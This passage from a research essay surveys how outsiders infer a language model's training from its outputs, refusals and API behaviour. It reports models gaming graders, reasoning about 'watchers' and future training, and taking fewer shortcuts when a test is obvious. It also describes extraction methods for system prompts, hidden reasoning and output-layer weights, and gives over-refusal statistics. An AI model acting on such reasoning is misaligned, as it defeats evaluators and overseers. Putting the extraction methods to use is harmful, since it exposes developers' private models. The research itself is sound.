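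| Measure | Base model | After fine-tuning on examples | After PPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different word pairs ÷ all word pairs | 0.631 | 0.521 | 0.422 | 0.520 |
| Different words ÷ all words, in 100-word segments | 0.673 | 0.651 | 0.633 | 0.640 |

By the first measure, about half of the drop in variety between the base model and the PPO model came from ordinary fine-tuning, before any preference tuning. DPO made almost no further difference. Low variety could therefore come from preference tuning or from fine-tuning on examples alone.

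The first measure also exaggerates the effect if the PPO model wrote longer answers, because longer texts repeat more word pairs. Its answers probably were longer, since it used 25,205 word pairs exactly once, compared with 9,507 for the base model. On the second measure, which does not depend on length, the PPO model's variety was only 6% below the base model's.

Response length, headings and agreement with the user are not specific to preference tuning. A system prompt can ask for all of them, and a student model can learn them from a teacher model's outputs. An investigator who can change the system prompt may be able to rule it out as the cause, but this would not rule out learning from a teacher.

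### What a model writes without a prompt

In August 2025 the researcher Jack Morris generated 10 million samples from gpt-oss-20b without giving it a prompt. The model made up mathematics and programming problems and reasoned about how to solve them. Almost none of the samples resembled web text or ordinary chatbot conversations.

Pretraining alone would not normally lead to this. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) compared the output of small open models with their known pretraining data, and found that unprompted text resembled the data more closely than continuations of a given document did. If gpt-oss had only been pretrained, on a typical mixture, it should have written a lot of web text.

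Kwon and Zou (2026) ran a similar experiment on 16 open models from four families in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* They gave each model short openings with no topic, such as "Actually,", without the usual chat formatting. Programming (27.1%) and mathematics (24.6%) made up just over half of the gpt-oss output, compared with 22.7% of Qwen's and 19.9% of DeepSeek's. The gpt-oss models also wrote harder problems. A judge model rated 68.2% of their programming text as advanced or expert, compared with 27.6% of Llama's.

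All 16 models had gone through post-training, so the gpt-oss pattern isn't a general side effect of it. The share of mathematics and code was still much lower than in Morris's samples, perhaps because openings such as "This article presents," tend to lead to other kinds of text.

These results are good evidence that gpt-oss trained heavily on difficult problems with written-out reasoning. Reinforcement learning is a likely source, and *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) describes gpt-oss-20b as post-trained with reinforcement learning techniques related to those used for OpenAI's o3. But the samples would look much the same if OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on another model's solutions, or had included many such solutions in pretraining. The high embedding norms of reasoning words in gpt-oss, discussed earlier, don't distinguish between these explanations either.

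The samples also can't show what was missing from the training data. Kwon and Zou found that less than 0.2% of the gpt-oss output in their experiment concerned law, but they note that the models are not necessarily worse than others on legal benchmarks.

Chat products add chat formatting to every request. When Kwon and Zou did the same, models tended to reply with a short question about what the user wanted.

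### Recovering post-training examples

On an open model, an investigator can use the chat template to look for particular training examples. The template is a set of markers that separate the user's messages from the model's, and developers typically introduce it in post-training. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave models only the beginning of the template, up to where a user's message would start. The models then wrote both the user's message and an answer.

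The researchers used a separate program to turn each sample and each real training example into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They compared two texts by multiplying the lists together:

similarity = *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ

The program scales the lists so that identical texts score 1. After looking at pairs of texts with different scores, the researchers chose 0.95 as the threshold for memorization.

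Barbero and colleagues tested this on OLMo 2, whose developers published its 939,000 fine-tuning examples. One sample scored 0.986 for similarity to a real arithmetic question, with the same numbers, the same correct answer and the same exponents missing from the working. A character-by-character comparison gave the pair only 0.699, well below the usual threshold of 0.9, mainly because the wrong answer choices were different. The researchers estimate that comparing characters would miss at least nine-tenths of the recoverable examples.

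A high similarity score is weaker evidence than a long word-for-word match, because a model that has learned the form of a question could invent one that closely resembles a real example. Comparing the samples with a similar dataset that the model never trained on would show how often this happens. The template raised the average score against the closest training example only moderately, from 0.857 with just the marker that begins a document to 0.892.

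The recovered examples were still useful for training. A smaller OLMo 2 model trained on about 930,000 of them scored 78.5% on GSM8K, compared with 73.8% for a model trained on the originals, but it scored only 50.3% on an instruction-following test, compared with 66.2%. The samples probably included too few instruction-following examples, so their mix of subjects is not a reliable guide to the original mix.

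Barbero and colleagues also recovered problems used in reinforcement learning. They drew 100,000 samples from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained with PPO on public problems, and found that some samples repeated those problems word for word. This surprised them because reinforcement learning rewards the answer and does not directly train the model to write the question. The model's probability of generating some questions rose from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵ during training.

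They do not know why. One possibility is that models often restate a question before answering it, so rewarding the answer also trains the model to produce the question's wording. Training on mathematics could also have made all mathematics questions more probable, including ones the developers never used.

An investigator cannot assume that a recovered example came from post-training. Barbero and colleagues found that models were much more likely to memorize fine-tuning examples when pretraining had included similar ones. The method also doesn't work directly on closed models, whose developers control the template.

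### Membership tests for preference data and practice problems

Testing for a particular example requires a different score for each method. For preference data, Feng and colleagues compare the model with a version from before preference tuning:

score = *p*(chosen, after) ÷ *p*(chosen, before) − *p*(rejected, after) ÷ *p*(rejected, before)

If training made the chosen answer twice as probable and the rejected one half as probable, the score is 1.5. On the Stack Exchange data, the test had an AUC of 0.93 for a model trained with DPO but only 0.52 for one trained with PPO. DPO trains the chat model on the answers themselves, while PPO uses them only to train the reward model. If the developer may have used PPO, a negative result is therefore almost no evidence that the data wasn't used.

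The test can also fail on DPO models. On film reviews, where the preferred answer was always the more positive one, the AUC for the same DPO model was 0.56. The rule was so easy that the model could learn it without memorizing the examples.

*Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for whether a problem was used in reinforcement learning. This kind of training doesn't teach the model to reproduce a fixed answer, so the test compares how often the model solves the problem before and after training, and how much its attempts change. The AUC was around 0.8 on mathematics problems. The test was weak on problems the model could already solve, because they cause little further learning, as the formula for the advantage predicts.

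Both tests require token probabilities and an earlier version of the model. The developer of a closed model would have to supply the earlier version, so for now these tests are mainly useful for open models.

### Reasoning about graders and training

If a model has learned to pass graders, its written reasoning may mention them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, looked for this in checkpoints of o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of samples in which o3 recognized that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. Reasoning about rewards and oversight also became more common in engineering tasks. In at least one test, it increased while total reasoning length stayed about the same.

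The o3 model reasoned about "hidden tests" and came to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be checking its work. Since the versions of the model studied all come from one known training run, the results are good evidence that reinforcement learning made such reasoning more common.

The absence of such reasoning from a finished model is much weaker evidence. In one test, the share of samples containing it fell from 54.9% late in this stage to 2.7% in the released o3. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell whether the model had stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped writing about it. In ordinary ChatGPT use, they confirmed such reasoning in about 0.03% of the model's turns. An outsider would have to read more than 3,000 turns to expect one example, and many products hide the full reasoning.

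Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describe a test that does not rely on what the model writes about graders. They train two copies of a model on invented documents. In one set, graders reward a compact way of writing Python loops, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. In the other, the preferences are reversed. They then measure

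grader gap = share of compact loops if graders prefer them − share if graders prefer ordinary loops

The gap tended to grow during o3's reinforcement learning, while the model's preference for other authorities stayed near zero. But the researchers also fine-tuned a gpt-oss model on examples of deferring to graders, without further reinforcement learning, and its gap was also large. The test can therefore show that a model defers to graders, but it can't identify which kind of training caused this.

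The same uncertainty affects a more unusual case. In October 2026, Højmark and Newman reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally reasons about how its actions could affect later training. For example, it sometimes considers that a bad action might be reinforced and become more likely in future. The researchers, who work at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, noticed this during standard tests that did not mention training or future models, so the wording of the tests is an unlikely cause.

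Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit developed from reasoning about graders during reinforcement learning. Developers' disclosures fit this. The technical report *GLM-5* (2026) describes large-scale reinforcement learning on agent tasks for an earlier model in the series. *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* reports similar reasoning in one of OpenAI's own models during reinforcement learning.

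But GLM-5.3 could also have learned to reason this way from published research about AI training, or from another model's reasoning in its fine-tuning data. The developers had trained GLM-4.5's agents partly on the model's own outputs, which can carry a habit from one round of training to the next. GLM-5.3's reasoning about future training mentions both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the wording isn't evidence for one explanation over another. Checking whether the habit grew during reinforcement learning would require saved versions of the model.

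Shortcuts are another sign that a model was trained against a grader, but a model may take fewer of them when it is obvious that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a blog post by peralice (2026), reports a small, tentative experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it to cheat. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt added that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same addition hardly changed the rate, which went from 57% to 53%. If an investigator finds few shortcuts in Fable 5.2, the main reason might therefore be that the test was obvious.

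### How OpenAI traced "goblin" to a reward

Developers occasionally trace a model's habit to its cause and publish the result, which outsiders can use to check their own methods. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigated why the company's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose 175% after the release of GPT-5.1.

The first clue was that "Nerdy", an optional personality, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. Nerdy's system prompt asked for playful language, so an outsider could reasonably have attributed the difference to the prompt.

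OpenAI could investigate further because it had the training records. It compared answers that used the creature words with answers to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to favor the answers with the words. During training, the words became more common in answers with the Nerdy prompt, and by nearly the same proportion in answers without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the personality to the model's general behavior.

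The habit could then spread again through fine-tuning. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it used "goblin" and "gremlin" even more than GPT-5.4. OpenAI found many examples with these words in the model's fine-tuning data, and its training had begun before OpenAI found the problem. An outsider who tested only GPT-5.5 could not have told whether it had learned the habit from a reward, earlier models' answers, or both.

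Researchers are developing more general methods for this kind of tracing. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Like OpenAI's investigation, it studies the training process, which outsiders rarely see.

### Which signs distinguish reinforcement learning from other training

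Long written reasoning is probably the most familiar sign of reinforcement learning, but it does not show that a model was trained that way, because a model can also learn it from another model's outputs. DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models by fine-tuning existing models on about 800,000 samples from DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3-8B also learned to reason from a larger model. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, none of these models had any reinforcement learning of their own. Small models are commonly trained through this kind of distillation because, as *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) explains, it is cheaper and works better for them.

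The weights can contain better evidence. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) tried to reproduce reasoning models by activating reasoning mechanisms in their base models at suitable moments. This recovered about 76% of the performance for four models trained with reinforcement learning, and far less for distilled ones. But QwQ-32B, which was fine-tuned and then trained with reinforcement learning, resembled the distilled models, so the method could miss reinforcement learning in any model trained with both.

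The table shows which other causes could produce each sign, and what evidence would help to separate them.

| Sign | Fine-tuning on a model's answers | System prompt | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, formatted or agreeable answers | Yes | Yes | Answers without the prompt; versions from before and after preference tuning |
| Long reasoning | Yes | Partly | Weights of the model and its base model |
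| Unprompted math and code problems | Yes | No | A version from before reinforcement learning |
| Reasoning about graders | Yes | Yes, if it mentions a test | Several versions from the same training run |
| An odd recurring word | Yes | Yes | Reward scores for answers with and without the word |
| A practice problem repeated word for word | Yes | No, unless it contains the problem | The problem's probability before and after training, compared with unused problems |

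None of these signs identifies reinforcement learning from outputs alone. The most informative is a practice problem that the model repeats. If the problem is long and unusual enough, it shows that the model trained on that text, though the training stage remains uncertain. The other signs are mainly useful for choosing what to investigate.

Developers can also use both methods on a single model. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* reports that DeepSeek trained R1 in several rounds, using a model from one round of reinforcement learning to write fine-tuning examples for the next. A habit could begin with a reward in the first round and reach the final model through those examples, so it would come from both methods.

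## Inferring safety fine-tuning from refusals

An investigator can look for signs of safety fine-tuning in what a model refuses. Refusals are easier to study than most signs of reinforcement learning because the investigator can change one detail of a request and see whether the model still refuses. But a filter or system prompt can cause the same refusal without any training, so the investigator must also work out what caused it.

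### Mapping where a model refuses

A single refusal is weak evidence because any part of the request may have caused it. To find the cause, an investigator can:

1. Write many pairs of requests that differ in only one feature, such as the country, the language or a single word.
2. Send each request several times, always in a new conversation. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same request may get a refusal on one attempt and an answer on the next.
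3. Sort the replies into full answers, partial answers, refusals and redirections, in which the model sends the user elsewhere instead of helping.
4. Compare the rates for the two versions, then repeat the process with other features.

Repeating one pair gives a more precise result for that pair, but adding pairs is usually more useful because any one pair may be unusual. An investigator who tests 100 features that have no effect should expect about five to show a statistically significant difference at the usual 95% level, so surprising results need a second test on new pairs.

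Researchers sort replies in different ways. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) counts a reply as a partial refusal if the model does the task but adds a disclaimer or an ethical objection. The researchers first searched for each model's stock refusal phrases, then had a language model sort the remaining replies. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-point scale from a direct answer to a reply that refuses even safe, related requests or ends the conversation.

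*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies political censorship using matched requests about lawful, nonviolent activities, such as organizing a petition. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and a fictional place, which differed only in the city names and the word for the government. The table shows how often the models refused in English.

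| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four US models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

There were 72 requests for each setting and one reply per model, so each percentage for the Chinese models comes from 288 replies. They refused 248 of the requests about China and 69 of those about a foreign democracy, a difference of 62.2 percentage points. The uncertainty is

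standard error = √(0.861 × 0.139 ÷ 288 + 0.240 × 0.760 ÷ 288) ≈ 0.032

95% confidence interval = 0.622 ± 1.96 × 0.032 ≈ 56 to 68 points

With 20 replies per version, the same rates would give an interval of about 38 to 86 points. The formula treats the replies as independent, although they come from just four models and 18 topics. Liu and colleagues accounted for the overlap in topics and got almost the same standard error, 3.1 points.

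The Chinese models refused at similar rates for foreign and fictional places, so they were not simply reacting to place names. But the US models also refused far more often when a request concerned China. If Liu and colleagues had tested only Chinese models, they might have attributed the whole gap to Chinese censorship rules, when part of it may have another cause, such as caution about risks to people in China.

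### Political categories and differences between languages

A refusal map can suggest which categories a developer had in mind. Political scientists have found that Chinese censors restrict posts more when they could help people organize than when they merely criticize the government. The Chinese models followed a similar pattern, refusing 59.7% of requests for help with organizing and 32.6% of requests to express an opinion. The difference also appeared when the activity *supported* the government (53.7% and 23.6%). For matched nonpolitical activities, the difference was only eight percentage points.

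The refusals did not exactly match censorship practice, because the models also refused 42% of requests that criticized a government without organizing anyone. In a separate test in Chinese, three of the four models correctly labeled such requests as non-organizing 95.2% of the time, so they could tell the difference. Developers may have made the rules broad to avoid trouble with regulators, or the effects of training on other harmful subjects may have spread to politics. Liu and colleagues could not separate these explanations from the influence of the training text.

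Comparing whole groups of models is less informative than changing one feature within a model. Liu and colleagues also asked whether Chinese models refuse political requests more than other requests of similar severity. The gap between Chinese and US models was 18.4 points wider for political requests, but randomly relabeling the models produced a difference at least that large 24% of the time. Without GPT-4o and Gemini, the difference fell to −0.9 points.

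The ranking of models also depends on the subject of the requests. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) describes RefusalBench, which contains 166 requests of kinds that leading models typically refuse. Higher scores mostly mean fewer refusals. DeepSeek V3 scored 28.1, GPT-5 scored 11.3, and Hermes 4, whose developer wrote the benchmark, scored 57.1.

A model can also withhold help in different ways in different languages. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, the gap in refusals between China and foreign countries shrank by about 42 points. But the Chinese models deflected in 23% of their answers, often by directing the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. Counting deflections as refusals widened the gap again, though it remained smaller than in English.

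Overall refusal rates can hide such differences. From July to September 2025, *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) measured refusal rates of 2.5% for DeepSeek in English and 2.7% in Chinese, but the topics it refused most often differed. The top three in English included freedom of speech in China, and the top three in Chinese included the anti-corruption purge.

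Some differences between languages may not come from safety fine-tuning. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which even Western models avoided topics banned in China when users wrote in Simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland, but not in Traditional Chinese. This is probably because censorship had already removed those topics from much of the Simplified Chinese text used for training.

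Noels and colleagues also looked for information that models left out. They collected 156,486 descriptions of political figures from 14 models in the six official UN languages. Only 3.3% were refusals. They counted an omission when a model didn't mention something that most of the other models did, such as a war crime accusation. Models tended to either refuse or omit information, but rarely did both to a large extent, so measuring refusals alone would miss some censorship. Comparing models with each other is an imperfect test, though, since they may all leave out the same fact.

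### Finding forbidden topics automatically

An investigator who writes every request by hand will find only the restrictions they thought to test. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) built a program that gets a model to name sensitive topics and uses each one to find others. The program then checks whether the model refuses requests for help with each topic.

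The program was first tested on Tulu 3, an open model whose published safety training data covers 36 topics. With a budget of 1,000 prompts, it found 30 of these according to the paper's table, or 31 according to the abstract. Simply asking the model to list its forbidden topics found 28, nearly as many. Both methods missed topics that concern how a user talks to the model, such as sharing a dream.

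The program was more useful on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that DeepSeek had fine-tuned for reasoning. It found refusals on topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party that simple questioning had not revealed. DeepSeek's version has the same base as Meta's, so any refusals that appear only in DeepSeek's version must come from the later training, probably through distillation from DeepSeek-R1.

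DeepSeek's version also tended to skip its reasoning when it refused. In a balanced sample of 300 replies, the reasoning section was empty in 96% of refusals. But only 60% of the replies with an empty section were refusals, because the model also skipped reasoning before some short answers and some longer ones that followed the official Chinese position.

Perplexity, an AI search company, had fine-tuned another version to remove the censorship and found none left on its own benchmark. Rager and colleagues found that the refusals returned when they compressed the model's weights to 8-bit numbers. Companies often compress models to run them more cheaply, so the same model could refuse different requests on two services.

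The researchers also ran the program on Claude Haiku 3.5, a closed model. They could not calculate what share of its forbidden topics they had found, because Anthropic has not published the model's safety data.

### Refusals of harmless requests and stock phrases

Refusals of harmless requests, known as over-refusal, can reveal which features of a request a model learned to associate with harm. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of "How to kill a python process", an ordinary programming question. If a model refuses to answer it, the word "kill" is probably the cause. An investigator can check by replacing "kill" with "stop".

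Older over-refusal benchmarks no longer reveal much about leading models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the six models it tested scored close to the maximum on them. The models may have become better at recognizing harmless requests, or their developers may have trained on the published prompts.

Over-refusal is still common in some models that take spoken requests. *AOR-Bench* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, and MiMo-V2-Omni 45.4%. Rates for the same model varied noticeably across three system prompts, so a single measured rate cannot be attributed to fine-tuning alone.

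The wording of refusals can suggest that a developer used templated training examples. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 72% of 144 unexplained GPT-4o refusals consisted of the same sentence, "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." The larger of two Llama 3.1 models used almost the same sentence, while the smaller usually wrote "I can't fulfill that request." A shared phrase is therefore poor evidence that two developers used the same data, and different phrases don't show that two models come from different developers. Newer models explain their refusals in more varied language, which leaves fewer stock phrases to compare.

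### Telling trained refusals from filters

The same refusal can come from the model's training, a system prompt, a classifier that checks inputs or outputs, or a different model that has taken over the conversation. The table shows the traces each may leave.

| Source of the refusal | Traces | How they can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Ordinary text; the refusal persists without a system prompt or when the investigator runs the weights directly | The cause may be pretraining, not safety fine-tuning |
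| System prompt | The refusal disappears when the investigator changes the prompt | Users of a chat app usually can't remove its prompt |
| Classifier | An error, a stop code or an answer that breaks off | The provider may substitute an ordinary-looking message |
| Routing to another model | The response names a different model; speed or style changes suddenly | The provider may not report which model answered |

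Stop codes are the clearest evidence that a refusal came from a classifier. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the company's API returns the code "refusal" when a classifier stops a reply, an error when a request fails an input check, and ordinary text when the model itself writes the refusal. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* adds that the code can come with a category, such as "cyber" or "bio". However, an Anthropic billing guide indicates that the model's own refusals may also produce the stop code, so the code is better evidence of a classifier when it names a category.

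A classifier can also hide the effects of training. If it blocks a request before the model writes anything, testers can't tell whether the model would have answered. Liu and colleagues counted blocks by a provider's filter as refusals, so their rates for closed models describe the whole service. But they also found a smaller China gap in two open-weight models (36.8% against 22.2%), which suggests some of this behavior is in the weights.

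An answer that breaks off partway through suggests that a classifier was checking the output. The investigator has to stream the reply to see the break. When an API customer has set up a fallback model and waits for the complete reply, Anthropic discards the unfinished text and returns only the fallback model's answer.

Repeated wording is less reliable evidence of a filter, because training can also produce identical refusals, as the fixed phrases of the Llama models show. Noels and colleagues assumed that identical refusals to different questions were preset messages from a filter, and that refusals learned in fine-tuning would vary. They also collected answers from Gemini with its adjustable filters turned off and with the default settings, but their list of models gives a different version of Gemini for each setting, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the filters.

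Response times are ambiguous too, because safety checks, heavy traffic and longer reasoning can all cause delays. OpenAI tells some users that a request needs additional safety checks, "which can take extra time". In Anthropic's API, the wait for a fallback model's first words includes the time spent on the blocked attempt. In the forum post *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a programmer reported that OpenAI's coding tool had become slower and felt different, but the stronger evidence was a log showing that GPT-5.2 had answered.

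Comparing products can help, because developers may put different safeguards around the same model. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the safeguards in the API differ from those in Codex, its coding agent. If the same model answers a request through one product and consistently refuses it through the other, training alone cannot explain the difference. The investigator should use the same account for both, since Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes classifiers whose decisions depend partly on how much the company trusts the account. The classifiers also check files, memory and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger them.

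Routing can invalidate a whole series of measurements. After a fallback in Anthropic's API, later requests in the same conversation may go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. An investigator who doesn't check the model's name on every response could measure the wrong model. Anthropic's apps announce the switch and label the answer. ChatGPT disclosed less in September 2025, when OpenAI began testing a system that could route individual messages on sensitive or emotional subjects to another model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked, but The Decoder reported that it did not otherwise notify users.

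Sometimes an investigator can't tell what caused a refusal. In a chat app that shows only the final text, a refusal learned in training looks the same as one caused by a hidden system prompt or written by an undisclosed second model. The investigator can then describe the product's behavior but can't attribute the refusal to fine-tuning. Even a refusal that clearly comes from training may not be representative if the model detected that it was being tested.

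### The document reconstructed from Claude Opus 4.5

A refusal map reveals a developer's instructions only indirectly, but one user recovered a long document of such instructions almost in full. Willison (2025), in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document*, recounts that Richard Weiss was trying to extract Claude Opus 4.5's system prompt in late 2025 when some replies mentioned a section called "soul_overview". He asked for it, and the model wrote about 14,000 tokens on the character and values Anthropic wanted it to have.

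Models often invent such documents, so a plausible text was not enough. The key evidence was that Weiss generated the document ten times and the only difference he saw was one missing parenthetical remark. An invented document should change from one attempt to the next. Even if the model were 99% certain of each token, the chance of writing the same 14,000 tokens on a second attempt would be

0.99¹⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁶¹

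This reasoning only works if the model samples tokens with some randomness, because a model that always picks the most likely token would repeat an invented document just as consistently. It therefore helps that other people also obtained identically worded passages, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model's 'Soul'*.

The text's consistency did not establish where it came from or whether it was accurate, because a hidden system prompt would also produce the same text each time, and a model can misremember a passage in the same way on every attempt. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, confirmed that the text was based on a real document and that the company had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning. She added that the extracted versions were not always completely accurate but that most were "pretty faithful".

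In January 2026 Anthropic published a later version, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), and explained it in *Claude's new constitution*. The table compares this version with passages from the reconstruction that Willison and Tangermann quoted in *Anthropic's "Soul Overview" for Claude Has Leaked*.

| Subject | Reconstruction | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's mission | "develop AI that is safe, beneficial, and understandable" | "ensure that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI" |
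| Building a technology it considers dangerous | "This isn't cognitive dissonance but rather a calculated bet" | "We don't think this is a contradiction; rather, it's a calculated bet" |
| Why a model may be unsafe | "explicitly or subtly wrong values" | "overtly or subtly harmful values" |
| How well Claude should understand the reasons for rules | "could construct any rules we might come up with itself" | The same words |

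The two versions share 28 consecutive words after "calculated bet", on why safety-focused companies should be among the leading developers. The reconstruction came first, so the model could not have copied these words from the published version. Two Anthropic employees who shared the announcement on a forum noted that the new constitution contains almost all of the earlier document's content but is more than twice as long. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, put its length at over 35,000 tokens.

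The comparison confirms the reconstruction's main arguments and some of its exact wording, but it can't measure the error rate. Where the texts differ, either Claude reproduced the original incorrectly or Anthropic revised it after training Opus 4.5. Determining which happened would require the version Anthropic used for that model.

Claude's constitution doesn't specify everything Claude learned to refuse. According to Anthropic, Claude uses the constitution to write training conversations and rank possible responses, and the company may add separate guidelines on subjects such as cybersecurity and medical advice. Askell and colleagues warn that the model's behavior may not always match the document. Even with a perfect copy, an investigator would have to test which cybersecurity requests Claude refuses.

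## Developer measures that make inference harder

Developers can remove or alter many of the signals that outside investigators rely on, often for reasons other than concealment, such as stopping competitors from copying a model, avoiding copyright claims or making training cheaper. Some measures mainly hide how a developer trained or changed a model. These are worse for investigators because they can lead to a wrong answer instead of no answer.

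### Token probabilities and logit bias

Many membership and contamination tests, including Min-K%, canary ranking and the test that shuffles a benchmark's questions, require token probabilities. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) showed that these probabilities can also reveal part of a model's design. It used them to recover the hidden dimension of several OpenAI models, a rough indicator of size, through the public API.

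A model's last step multiplies a list of *h* numbers, which represents the text so far, by a fixed matrix of weights. The result is a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Because the hidden dimension *h* is much smaller than the vocabulary, the scores can't vary freely. If *h* were 2, every list of scores would be a combination of the same two basic lists, whatever the prompt. The researchers therefore found *h* by collecting the scores for many prompts and calculating how many basic lists they needed to reproduce them all.

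The API returned probabilities for only a few top tokens, but it also let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, a setting called logit bias. The researchers raised a few tokens at a time until they reached the top, always including the same comparison token, B. The bias then cancels out:

log *p*(A) − log *p*(B) = (logit A + bias) − (logit B + bias) = logit A − logit B

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes an attack that recovered the final matrix of two small OpenAI models, in an equivalent form, for under $20. The attack confirmed that the models had hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048, and it also recovered the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

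Every defense the paper discusses has a drawback. Removing the logit bias setting is the simplest, but customers use it to control what a model writes. Another adds random noise, so an outsider who applied the method correctly would overestimate the model's width.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness and pointed out that it was also useful to customers. The basic lists differ between models, so customers can use them as a signature to check whether a provider has changed a model.

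OpenAI's current restrictions go further. *Using GPT-6* tells programmers not to request token probabilities when the model reasons before answering. Users can't turn reasoning off on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so neither model provides token probabilities. They can turn it off on three cheaper models in the family, but those may have different training data.

Developers are also removing control over temperature, the setting that determines how random a model's word choices are. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, written for customers who use Claude through OpenRouter, Claude Sonnet 5 ignores the setting. A researcher who sets it to zero to get the most likely answer will get a randomly sampled one instead, without any warning.

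Investigators can still estimate a probability *p* from *n* sampled answers, but the error is large when *p* is small:

relative standard error = √((1 − *p*) ÷ (*n* × *p*))

If a word has a probability of 0.001, estimating that probability with an error of 10% takes about 100,000 samples. An API that returned the probability would give it in one request.

### Hidden reasoning

Developers guard a model's written reasoning even more closely, because competitors can use it as training data. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls reasoning a "prime target". O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) reports that OpenAI found student models trained on exact reasoning did better at coding and defensive security work than those trained on summaries.

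Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that no setting in the company's API returns Claude's raw reasoning. Customers receive an encrypted copy, which they send back so that Claude can continue from it. They can also request a summary written by a different model. On newer models the summary is off by default, and several models may refuse to write out their reasoning in the answer.

Encryption alone did not stop people from copying the models' reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes how users edited the conversation before an encrypted block to get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reported a similar operation, whose operators manipulated the models without breaking any encryption. Both companies now check whether anyone has changed the earlier messages. If so, OpenAI drops the reasoning, while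 Anthropic returns an error unless the customer has chosen to drop it.

In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier requests succeeded 54.0% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026). The tests used six attacking models, so the figures may not hold against people who invent new methods.

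When developers hide or summarize a model's reasoning, outside researchers lose some of their best evidence about reinforcement learning. A summary by another model might omit the odd vocabulary that o3 developed for its graders, such as "watchers", and the summary's style is partly the summarizer's. Researchers can still estimate how long Anthropic's models reasoned, because Anthropic bills for the full reasoning even when it hides the text. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, notes that prominent early work on reasoning had built on Gemini's visible reasoning before Google hid it, probably because it feared distillation. O’Shei raises a more practical objection, that the reasoning often gives the first sign that an agent is going wrong.

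### Deduplication, filters and rewritten text

Removing duplicate documents from training data saves computing power but also weakens tests that look for recited text. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found that models trained on deduplicated text produced memorized passages about a tenth as often. An investigator would need roughly ten times as many attempts to find the same amount of recited text.

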